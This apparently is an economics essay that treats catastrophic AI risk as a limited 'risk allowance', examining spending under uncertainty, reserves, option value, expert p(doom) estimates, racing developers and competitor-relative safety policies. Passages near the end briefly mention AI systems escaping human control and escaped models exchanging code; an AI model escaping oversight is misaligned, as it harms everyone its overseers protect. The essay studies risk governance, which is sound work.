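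Suppose that the remaining allowance averages 0.10 and follows an exponential distribution, so the expected amount left stays at 0.10 however much the society has already used. A year's benefit is the square root of the risk taken, and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The best plan is a constant risk of 0.30 per cent a year until the allowance runs out, after 33 years on average. Using an extra unit now adds the marginal benefit, while saving it lets the society continue at the same annual risk for slightly longer, which adds the average benefit. For a square root, the average benefit is twice the marginal benefit, but a benefit at the uncertain date when the allowance runs out is worth, on average, half as much as one today. Using the unit and saving it are therefore equally good.

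With a known allowance of 0.10, the same society would take a 0.60 per cent risk in the first year and cut its risk by 6 per cent a year. Uncertainty halves the first year's risk, but after about 12 years the uncertain planner takes more risk than one who knows the total. Richard Gilbert found this pattern in 1979 for exponential distributions, and Kumar extended the result to many other distributions. In all these cases, any extra caution caused by uncertainty is temporary.

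The theory assumes that an owner notices when the stock runs out, but a developer who exceeds a risk allowance would notice nothing. It therefore applies to a risk allowance only if someone, such as an inspectorate with better evidence than the developers have, will stop them at the true limit.

### When uncertainty calls for slower use

Whether uncertainty slows early use depends on the shape of the benefit curve. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two decades and logarithmic benefits, the total is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, and the society learns which at the start of the second decade. It should then take only 3.5 per cent of risk in the first decade, compared with 5.7 per cent if it knew the total was 10 per cent.

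This is because a shortage lowers the benefit more than an equal surplus raises it. If the society takes 4 per cent in the first decade, it will have either 1 or 11 per cent left for the second. Another unit of risk would then add either 100 or 9 to the benefit, an average of 55. If the society knew it had 6 per cent left, another unit would add only 17.

According to the University of Oslo note, uncertainty about the stock slows early use if the marginal benefit curve is convex, meaning that it flattens out as use increases, and speeds early use if the curve steepens instead. If marginal benefit falls in a straight line, only the average stock matters. The base case assumes constant-curvature benefits, which make the marginal benefit curve convex, so uncertainty is a reason to use the allowance more slowly at first. In the straight-line example, where risk above 1 per cent a year added no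 benefit, uncertainty gives no reason to slow early use as long as yearly risk stays below 1 per cent.

Uncertainty about costs can have the opposite effect. *Resource Extraction, Uncertainty, and Learning* (Hoel, 1978) considers a mine with a known upper deposit and a lower one whose size and extraction cost become clear only when the upper one is empty. Uncertainty about the lower deposit's size makes the owner work the upper one more slowly, but uncertainty about its cost makes the owner work faster. The owner can use more of the lower deposit if its cost turns out low and less if it turns out high, so cost uncertainty makes that deposit more valuable on average. The same result applies to a plentiful substitute with an uncertain cost. If using more of the allowance would reveal how much a safe alternative to advanced AI costs, that would be a reason to use the allowance somewhat faster.

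### Five per cent or fifteen

Now suppose that nobody ever learns whether the total is 5 or 15 per cent. The following illustrative comparison uses the base case.

A planner who must never overspend treats the total as 5 per cent. A planner who uses the average treats it as 10 per cent and, if the true total is 5, unknowingly exceeds it after 23 years. A third planner accepts some chance of overspending but assigns a penalty to each unit of risk beyond the true total. Any unit between 5 and 15 per cent has an even chance of being too much, so this planner raises the planned total until one more unit is worth half the penalty. The table gives the penalty relative to the starting price of risk for a known total of 10 per cent.

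| Planner | Total planned | Risk in the first year | Overspent if the total is 5% | Unused if the total is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overspends | 5.0% | 0.15% | none | 10.0 points |
| Penalty of 3 times the price | 6.7% | 0.20% | 1.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Uses the average | 10.0% | 0.30% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Penalty of 1.5 times the price | 13.3% | 0.40% | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |

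Using the average is best only if the penalty is twice the price of risk. If the penalty is four times the price or more, the planner who weighs costs never risks overspending.

The right size of the penalty depends on why the limit exists. If crossing it would break a treaty and lead other countries to abandon their own limits, the penalty could be very large. If officials chose 10 per cent because it was a round number, a unit of risk just above the limit is hardly worse than one just below it.

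### What a reserve costs

A government that doubts its estimates can hold part of the allowance in reserve, or it can count every project as using more of the allowance than its estimated risk. Counting each project at double its estimated risk has the same effect as reserving half the allowance.

With logarithmic benefits, keeping half the allowance in reserve halves each year's progress. In the earlier example with the value of survival, raising a year's progress by 1 per cent was worth a thousandth of a year's wellbeing. At that value, the progress lost to each reserve is worth the following amounts.

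| Share held in reserve | Society stays within the total if true risk is at most | Benefits given up each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times the estimate | 4 days of wellbeing |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 8 days |
| 50% | 2 times | 25 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 84 days |
| 99% | 100 times | 168 days |

A small reserve sacrifices little because it removes only the least valuable progress. A reserve also makes catastrophe less likely, even if the estimates were right. If an endless future is worth 33 years of wellbeing, holding back half of a 0.10 allowance saves the equivalent of about 9 days of wellbeing a year, over a third of the value of the progress it gives up.

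Reserves work well against moderate errors, but a reserve large enough to protect against a hundredfold error would leave almost nothing to spend. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by at least that much. Officials could release some of the reserve if better evidence arrived, which is one reason to wait for information.

### Averaging an uncertain hazard rate

Suppose that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent and stays the same for 50 years. The chance of catastrophe over the period is then 33 per cent, the average of 4.9 per cent at the lower rate and 61.3 per cent at the higher one. Calculating it from the average rate of 1 per cent would overstate it as 39 per cent.

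Using the average rate overstates the risk for the same reason that adding up large probabilities does. In the bad case, the yearly risks add up to 0.95, but that sum counts the later risks in full, even though the world faces them only if it survives the earlier ones. Averaging the two rates before calculating the chance of catastrophe includes part of this overcount. The same arithmetic makes Weitzman's average discount rate fall for more distant dates.

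The lower average does not reduce the risk in the bad case, where people still face a 61 per cent chance of catastrophe and use nine and a half times an allowance of 0.10. The average falls below 39 per cent only because the risk in the bad case is so high that later risks add little to the chance of catastrophe.

The allowance would also last a century at 0.1 per cent a year but just over five years at 1.9 per cent. A government that used the average rate would stop after ten years, having spent either 0.01 or 0.19. It would still have little evidence about which, since ten years without a catastrophe lower the probability of the bad case only from 50 to 46 per cent.

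A government that wants to cap the probability of catastrophe needs the mean of the possible risk levels. If there is a nine in ten chance that a project's risk is 0.1 per cent and a one in ten chance that it is 30 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that the project ends in catastrophe is 3.1 per cent. Bates objects to averages for another reason, arguing in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to stress that the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is more likely than not below 3 per cent, which describes the likeliest situation but doesn't give the overall probability that the government wants to cap.

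### How far apart the estimates are

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a similar question. They had chosen to attend, and the difference shows how much such figures depend on who answers. Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

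Long discussion does not remove the disagreement. In late 2022, when AI was far weaker than it is now, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, AI would use less than a twentieth of a 0.10 allowance this century, and the limit would hardly matter.

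Some alarming estimates are for much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But their examples of catastrophic harm included a loss of more than $100 billion, which the world would survive, so those probabilities should not count against an allowance for the loss of the whole future.

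Economists who use such figures acknowledge that the estimates are weak. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call estimating the probability of doom "a daunting task" and offer only "rough numerical guesses" for the steps that lead to it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems. The paper's April 2026 version adds that the limits of expert judgment in this field have been little studied.

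### Whether such probabilities can support policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base any decisions on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there has never been an event like extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

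A forecaster's good record on other questions also does little to show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet under a common scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study the subject.

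Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess doesn't qualify. This applies to an allowance, since a company told to stop because the total has run out would want to know how officials had calculated it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the danger.

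The best reply, made by one reader of the essay, is that people who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Approving a project also implies a judgment about its danger. At the earlier price of $100 billion for each one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe, a government that approves a project worth $300 billion acts as if the risk is below three in ten thousand, even if it refuses to state a probability.

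Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is sensible when people mainly risk their own money or safety, but less convincing when a company exposes everyone else to the danger.

But this reply is a better argument for cautious decisions than for keeping a running account. Officials can approve or reject one project by judging only whether its risk exceeds a threshold, but to keep an allowance they must add up many estimates and know roughly how far off the total might be. Another reader objected that forecasts of doom already include guesses about how people will respond. A forecaster may give a low estimate because they expect governments to restrain AI, so a government that relaxed its limits because of the forecast would remove the basis for it.

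Better methods could narrow the gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a danger into steps and has experts estimate each one, first alone and then again after discussion. The experts also give a confidence interval, but it covers only their uncertainty within the model, so it leaves out any danger the model omits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers how confident analysts are in each estimate. An official account of the allowance could then give a probability, such as the chance that at least 0.02 remains, instead of a single balance.

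*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of the omitted dangers. Adding up probabilities correctly requires a list of separate events, and nobody can yet list all the ways in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Under the proposal, one team would keep writing detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimated the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The method would reduce the number of unimagined dangers but never eliminate them, so some of the reserve would have to cover risks that no one had thought of.

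The timing of risk is less sensitive to bad estimates than the total is. If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the base-case plan still uses 3 per cent of the remaining allowance each year, and projects keep the same ranking by benefit per unit of risk. But if the estimates could all be ten times too high or too low, a recorded total of 0.10 could mean a 1 per cent or a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe.

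## Irreversible risks and the value of waiting for information

A government that holds back part of its risk allowance may learn something useful about an AI system before it has to use the rest. This reason to wait is different from expecting safety to improve on a known schedule, because here the system stays the same and only people's knowledge of it changes.

### A system worth 4 now and 5 later

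Suppose an AI system would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has an even chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 32. Withdrawing the system after the first period would not prevent the loss. Researchers will find out by the end of that period whether the system is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. The figures are invented, and there is no discounting.

| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
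|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −12 | 4 |
| Wait, then deploy only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then deploy without learning anything | 10 | −22 | −6 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple cost-benefit test compares deploying now with never deploying, and the system passes because 4 is more than 0. Waiting is better still, because it loses 10 if the system is safe but saves 12 if the system is dangerous.

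If researchers learned nothing, the society would not deploy in the second period either, and waiting would be worth nothing. The whole advantage of 5 is therefore quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea using the example of wilderness that a planner could develop but never restore. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a planner who ignores this possibility will miss. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently studied a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent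 to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect.

The effect disappears if the choice is reversible. If withdrawing the system after one period prevented the loss, deploying now would be worth 15, three times as much as waiting.

Whether to wait also depends on the odds of danger and on how much people learn. The system passes the simple test if the chance of danger is below 62.5 per cent, but the society should deploy it now only if that chance is below about 45 per cent. At even odds, waiting is worthwhile only if researchers are very good at detecting danger. If they would recognise a dangerous system only nine times in ten, waiting would be worth 3.9, slightly less than deploying now.

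### The option value of Dixit and Pindyck

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised another measure, option value, in a 1994 book on business investment. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains how it differs from quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for a society that has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what a society gains from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best it could do if it had to choose between acting now and never acting. In the example, that is 5 minus 4, or 1.

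Traeger also distinguishes a "simple option value", the value of being able to deploy later without learning anything. It is zero in the example. A society should deploy now only if the result of the simple test exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value.

If the possible loss were 16 instead of 32, deploying now would be worth 12. Waiting would be worth 5, made up of 2 of simple option value and 3 of quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero, and the society should not wait, even though information would still be valuable if it did. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a delay.

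### What a saved unit of the allowance is worth

Under Hotelling's rule, an unspent unit of allowance keeps its value in today's terms. If officials also learn something before spending it, they can spend it better.

The earlier project has a benefit of $300 billion and an estimated risk of two units, at a price of $100 billion a unit. Suppose the estimate is an average, and the true risk is equally likely to be half a unit or three and a half units. Approving the project today is then worth $100 billion on average.

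A year of testing would show whether the risk is half a unit or three and a half units. By then the benefit would be worth $291 billion in today's terms. If the risk is half a unit, officials approve the project, for a net gain of $241 billion. If it is three and a half units, they reject the project and keep $350 billion worth of allowance for other uses. Waiting is worth about $121 billion on average, and the society should be willing to wait up to six years for the result.

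If a test is due in a year, the project needs a benefit of about $170 billion per unit of expected risk to justify going ahead immediately. A project whose risk is already well understood needs only $100 billion per unit. The government should therefore approve well-understood projects first, even if some poorly understood ones look slightly better on average.

### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

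In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the irreversibility effect to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the sectors that use it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and each has a probability η of never being able to switch back.

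People learn simply because time passes. In the main example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output this year > (chance that the disaster arrives this year) × η × (value lost by being stuck)

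The sectors with the least potential for damage should adopt the new technology first. Adoption in the other sectors should start slowly and speed up as people become confident that no disaster is coming. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new technology by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

The next table solves their rule for other values of η.

| Chance of being stuck (η) | First sector adopts after | Last sector adopts after |
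|---|---|---|
| 0% | no delay | no delay |
| 10% | 6 years | 22 years |
| 50% (their example) | 18 years | 43 years |
| 90% | 24 years | 52 years |

If AI can always be removed, there is no reason to wait, but even a one in ten chance of being unable to remove it justifies long delays. Measures that make AI easier to remove, such as keeping the old system working, could therefore bring its benefits decades sooner.

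It can be optimal to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities and most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a few years of delay hardly reduce them. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the first sector adopts it after 9 years instead of 18, but the last waits almost 60 years. This result holds only if the damages are large. If a sector would still gain on balance from the technology after a disaster, faster improvement speeds up adoption there.

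Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector according to the harm that firms ignore. If regulators can't set separate taxes, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it seems safe enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their timescales depend on guesses, and the damage in their model is mostly lost output, which people survive. Their most important assumption is that news of a disaster arrives at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

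### When only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. Gans calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where more use makes people more likely to discover a harm. In his two-period model, a planner who knew the AI was harmful would not adopt it.

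Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 each period, along with damage of 30 if the AI is harmful. Under lab learning, waiting one period reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful, while under learning by doing, a period of full use reveals this. The table gives the best level of use in the first period, without discounting.

| Chance that the AI is harmful | No learning | Lab learning, use irreversible | Learning by doing, use reversible | Learning by doing, use irreversible |
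|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | none | 100% | 75% |
| 35% | none | none | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | none | none | 100% | none |

If people learn about the AI's safety in the lab and can't withdraw the AI once it is in use, the planner waits, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If people learn by using the AI and can withdraw it, the planner should instead start using it immediately. At a 45 per cent chance of harm, full use has an expected loss of 3.5 in the first period but an expected gain of 5.5 in the second, when the planner continues only if the AI is safe. If use is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder, so both start with partial use.

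Gans thinks laboratories can test direct effects but often miss what happens when many people change their behaviour. A summary by the journal Economic Policy, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples. These are plausible cases for learning by doing, because society can see the harm and respond to it.

Using a system can teach people about its danger only if it produces warnings before a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to learn from the catastrophe itself. In the opening example, suppose that waiting teaches nothing and only use reveals the danger. Waiting is then worth nothing, so deploying is better because it is worth 4. A trial at a tenth of the scale is worth 4.9 if the possible loss is also a tenth as large, but if the trial could cause the whole loss, it is worse than never deploying.

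A small trial can limit the harm from some AI systems, such as a tutor used in ten schools. It offers much less protection with a system that might escape human control, because one copy could be enough to cause a catastrophe. For such a system, the case for learning by doing applies mainly to weaker versions that show the same faults but can't cause a catastrophe. Problems can also take a long time to surface in use. For example, a gap in Anthropic's safety filter went unnoticed for eleven months.

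### What waiting can destroy

Delay also causes irreversible harm. If a medicine that AI could design this year arrives next year instead, some patients will die waiting for it. The calculation includes these deaths in the first period's lost benefit, provided that officials value them properly. In the opening example, raising the first period's benefit from 10 to 12 makes deploying now worth 6, while waiting is still worth 5.

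These deaths are as final for the patients as a catastrophe would be, but only a catastrophe would also take away the society's option to deploy the system later. This is why the chance to learn more is a reason to wait in the example, although it doesn't show whether waiting is worth the lives lost.

Delay can also remove choices. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that people who wait may miss a window of opportunity, and that reversibility is a matter of degree. A pause in AI deployment could become permanent if the agency in charge never found the evidence good enough. In the opening example, if the chance of a permanent pause were above 20 per cent, waiting would be worth less than 4, and the society should deploy now.

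Precautions can be hard to undo in other ways. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, cite the example of a society that invests in pollution control, then learns that the damage is low and cannot instantly get its money back. A country that dispersed its AI researchers might likewise need years to rebuild its laboratories after learning that the systems were safe.

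### When better information favours spending now

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether people who expect better information should always be more careful today. For an all-or-nothing choice that fixes everything afterwards, expecting better information can only strengthen the case for waiting, because only someone who has waited can use it.

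Similarly, in Epstein's example, a planner who can pave farmland for highways but never restore it paves less if better information is coming. In a problem about saving, however, people divide their wealth between three periods and cannot recover what they spend in the first. If they expect to learn early what return their later savings will earn, they may spend either more or less in the first period.

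Epstein's general test is whether the value of a slightly larger first-period choice is a convex or concave function of the probabilities people will hold after the news. Better information spreads those probabilities further apart. If the function is convex, this spread raises the average value, so people should choose more in the first period. If it is concave, they should choose less, and if it is neither, the direction depends on the particular news.

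Spending a risk allowance closely resembles the saving problem. Suppose a society spends an allowance of 0.10 over three decades without discounting. In the third decade, a given step in AI will carry either the same risk as today or a ninth of it, with equal probability. The society may learn which before the second decade or only after it.

| Curvature of benefits (σ) | Risk in first decade if the news comes late | Risk in first decade if the news comes early |
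|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67% | 1.60% |
| 1 | 3.33% | 3.33% |
| 2 | 3.64% | 3.70% |

At σ = 0.5, the society is willing to concentrate its progress in one decade, so it saves more in case the third decade proves a very good time to spend. At σ = 2, it wants steady progress. Early news helps it divide the remaining allowance between the last two decades, so it can leave slightly less for them.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original effect. They argue that it holds widely and fails in the saving problem only when people care more about steady benefits than about the total. They consider this a special case, but for a risk allowance it covers every σ above 1, and such values are plausible if people adopt new capabilities slowly.

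Gollier and colleagues study an even closer case, a substance whose harm depends on total use, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. Better science will let people match later precautions to the true danger, which favours using more now. But it also makes their later exposure depend on what scientists find, and cautious people may prepare for that by using less now. For a standard family of utility functions, the second effect is stronger only if γ, the curvature of utility, is between 0 and 1. Most estimates of γ are above 1, so the prospect of better science would justify more early use. However, the harm in this model makes people poorer, and the result may not apply to a danger that could kill everyone.

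In the three-decade example, early news changes the first decade's risk by at most about 4 per cent. Uncertainty itself caused the much larger cut in the earlier example, where the size of the allowance was unknown. Here both columns have the same uncertainty and differ only in when the news arrives. The prospect of information matters far more for a single large deployment, where it can turn approval into delay, than for the overall pace at which a society spends its allowance.

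## What happens when rival developers draw on one allowance

Rivalry can change early spending far more than the prospect of better information does. If several developers draw on the same allowance, each has a reason to spend before the others do. Five developers would use half of a 0.10 allowance in less than five years, whereas a single planner would take 23 years.

### Five developers and one pool

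The following derivation applies a standard model of shared resources to a risk allowance. Suppose n developers draw on one allowance, of which S remains. Each gains logarithmic benefits from its own progress alone, discounts them at ρ, and sets its yearly risk, h_i, based on how much of the allowance remains. All developers stop when the allowance runs out.

If every developer takes a fixed share of what remains, a 1 per cent larger allowance lets each take 1 per cent more risk in every later year. That adds 0.01 to a developer's own benefit each year forever, which is worth 0.01/ρ today. One more unit of allowance is therefore worth 1/(ρS) to that developer. It keeps taking risk until the marginal benefit, 1/h_i, has fallen to that value, which gives

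h_i = ρS

Each of the n rivals takes the share ρ of the remaining allowance S that a single planner would take for everyone, so together they take nρS, or n times as much. The results below use ρ = 3 per cent and R = 0.10.

| Developers | Total risk in the first year | Half the allowance gone after | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 23 years | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 12 years | 5.5% |
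| 5 | 1.5% | 4.6 years | 2.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.3 years | 0.5% |

Five rivals who each discount the future at 3 per cent a year use the allowance exactly as fast as one planner who discounts at 15 per cent. If the rivals cause a catastrophe, it comes after about seven years on average, compared with 33 years for a single planner who discounts at 3 per cent.

The cause is that the other developers spend whatever one developer saves. A planner who counts the benefits to all five values another unit of allowance at 5/(ρS), while each rival values it at only 1/(ρS). Each rival therefore ignores four fifths of the scarcity rent, and with many rivals each would ignore almost all of it.

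Suppose one of the five developers saves a unit of the allowance for ten years. By then the other four have used 70 per cent of that unit, and discounting cuts the value of the rest by a quarter. But the allowance has shrunk so much that the saver's marginal benefit is 4.5 times as high as at the start. This exactly offsets both losses, so no developer can gain by slowing down alone.

All five developers would gain by slowing down together. Each would be as well off as under rivalry if they shared an allowance of just 0.9 per cent and spent it at the planner's pace. This result depends heavily on the assumption that benefits are logarithmic, which makes the near absence of progress in later decades an extremely large loss.

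The fivefold increase also depends on the shape of the benefit curve.

| Curvature of benefits (σ) | First-year risk, single planner | First-year risk, five rivals | Half gone after, single planner | Half gone after, five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60% | as much as engineers can manage | 12 years | almost at once |
| 1 | 0.30% | 1.50% | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.25% | 46 years | 28 years |

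At σ = 2, developers want steady progress, so each one, expecting rivals to use up the shared allowance, saves some for later years when little will be left. At σ = 0.5, a developer loses little by concentrating its progress in a short time, and it responds to faster rivals by speeding up even more. If AI removes the bottlenecks that make returns diminish within a year, the race becomes much worse.

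### Fishing fleets and binding commitments

The model comes from the economics of fishing. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied two participants who catch fish from the same stock, each taking account of the other's actions. Neither affects the other's market, so they affect each other only by depleting the stock. As in the derivation above, Levhari and Mirman assume that each participant responds to the number of fish left, not to the other's past behavior. Unlike a risk allowance, an overfished stock can recover, because fish breed.

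*Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset* describes overuse as the expected outcome when users cannot make binding commitments on how much they will take. *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource* (Reinganum and Stokey, working paper 1981, journal version 1985) examines how the length of such commitments matters when the resource never grows back.

Suppose the five developers all announce binding schedules for a fixed period. When the period ends, whatever is left of the allowance is open to everyone again, and they announce new schedules.

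| Length of each commitment | Risk taken in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| 1 year | 7.6% |
| 10 years | 6.4% |
| 30 years | 3.8% |
| 100 years | 2.7% |
| Permanent | 2.6% |

Permanent commitments restore the planner's pace, because nobody can take what another developer leaves unused. One-year commitments achieve almost nothing, because each developer still expects its rivals to use some of what it saves once the year ends.

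Economists do not fully agree on how rivals would behave in such models. *On the Oligopolistic Extraction of Non-renewable Common-Pool Resources* (1986) derives a condition that any equilibrium must meet and argues that this condition has "severe consequences" for earlier claims, including Reinganum and Stokey's, that certain equilibria exist.

The threat of retaliation could replace a binding contract. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) analyses this for fishing fleets that meet repeatedly. Suppose the five developers agree on the planner's pace and will return to the race for good if they catch anyone cheating. In the base case, a developer gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for about 46 years, because the race leaves everyone so much worse off. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 14 years.

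That threat is less credible than it looks, because returning to the race would also hurt the four honest developers. They might instead forgive the cheat and negotiate a new agreement, and a developer who expected forgiveness would have less reason to obey. Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987) therefore examines which agreements in the fish war would survive if the participants could renegotiate.

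### A limit that everyone sees coming

Developers may take risks sooner if they expect a limit later. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the corresponding effect in climate policy the green paradox. If owners of oil and coal expect governments to restrict fossil fuels later, they have a reason to extract and sell more today.

Suppose a government announces that it will cancel any unused allowance in ten years. Even a single planner would then raise the first year's risk from 0.30 to 1.16 per cent and use the whole 10 per cent by the deadline, rather than the 2.6 per cent it would otherwise have used by then. Five rivals would start at 5.8 per cent a year and use half the allowance in just over a year.

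A government can avoid much of this by counting all the risk that developers take from the day of the announcement. The details of the future limit also matter, because if officials plan to hand out shares in proportion to each company's past activity, every company gains from being more active before the limit starts.

The green paradox requires that developers can bring risk forward. If a shortage of chips or electricity already holds them back, an announcement can change little. Developers must also believe the government, because a threat they don't believe would neither speed them up nor slow them down.

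### How an AI race differs from a fishery

The benefits of AI progress are only partly private, whereas one fishing fleet's catch does nothing for its rivals. An AI company keeps its profits, but its customers also gain, and rivals learn from its published research. If all developers gained equally from any developer's progress, five of them would choose the same total pace as a single planner. They race because some benefits, such as market share or military advantage, go only to the leader.

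A catastrophe, by contrast, would kill the developer's own owners and staff along with everyone else, so the developer has a reason for caution that an overfishing fleet lacks. But this restraint is too weak. Without any allowance, each of five developers would take risk until the marginal benefit fell to the value of its own survival, while a planner who counted all five developers' losses would stop when the marginal benefit was still five times that high. With logarithmic benefits, the five together would again take five times as much risk as the planner would, and the excess would be larger if the planner also counted the rest of humanity. Rivalry therefore weakens both parts of the price of risk, the value of survival and the scarcity rent.

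An AI race may also have a winner, since a company or country that built a far superior system might be able to stop its rivals for good. Suppose each developer sees a 20 per cent chance every year that the race will end and leave it with no further benefit from the allowance. That chance acts like an addition to its discount rate, so it uses the remaining allowance at a rate of 23 per cent a year instead of 3. Together, five such rivals would use half of the allowance in about seven months.

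The possibility of a winner also makes retaliation a weaker deterrent. At this higher rate, a developer gains from cheating if it stays hidden for six years, down from 46. The true threshold would be lower because cheating also raises the cheater's chance of winning. A winner with no rivals could act like the single planner, which is an argument for ending the race early. But after one year of this race, only 3.2 of the 10 percentage points would be left for the winner to manage.

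### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety policies already let competitors' conduct affect how much risk the company accepts. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or implicitly, to the extra risk a company's model poses compared with competitors' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

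Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would then be small, and promised to press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's lapse, announce the change, keep stronger safeguards than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

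This makes some sense, because if terrorists can already get all the help they want from one company's model, a second company may achieve little by refusing them. The hazard then depends on the weakest safeguards instead of the sum of every company's risk. But Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is most dangerous or can easily switch to it. Two models with different strengths may also help attackers more than either one alone.

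The reasoning fails for loss of control. If one model carries a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the danger. Escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. The second model uses up as much of the allowance as the first, even if such models are already common.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could erode safety. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer leads all the others to drop their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits this, but the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. In the "boiling frog" case, every company makes small concessions that seem harmless on their own. Suppose that six companies each add 0.1 percentage points to their yearly risk every year, judging each increase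 negligible. Their combined risk is 0.6 per cent in the first year, 1.2 per cent in the second and 3 per cent in the fifth. Together they use up an allowance of 0.10, or 10 per cent, early in the sixth year.

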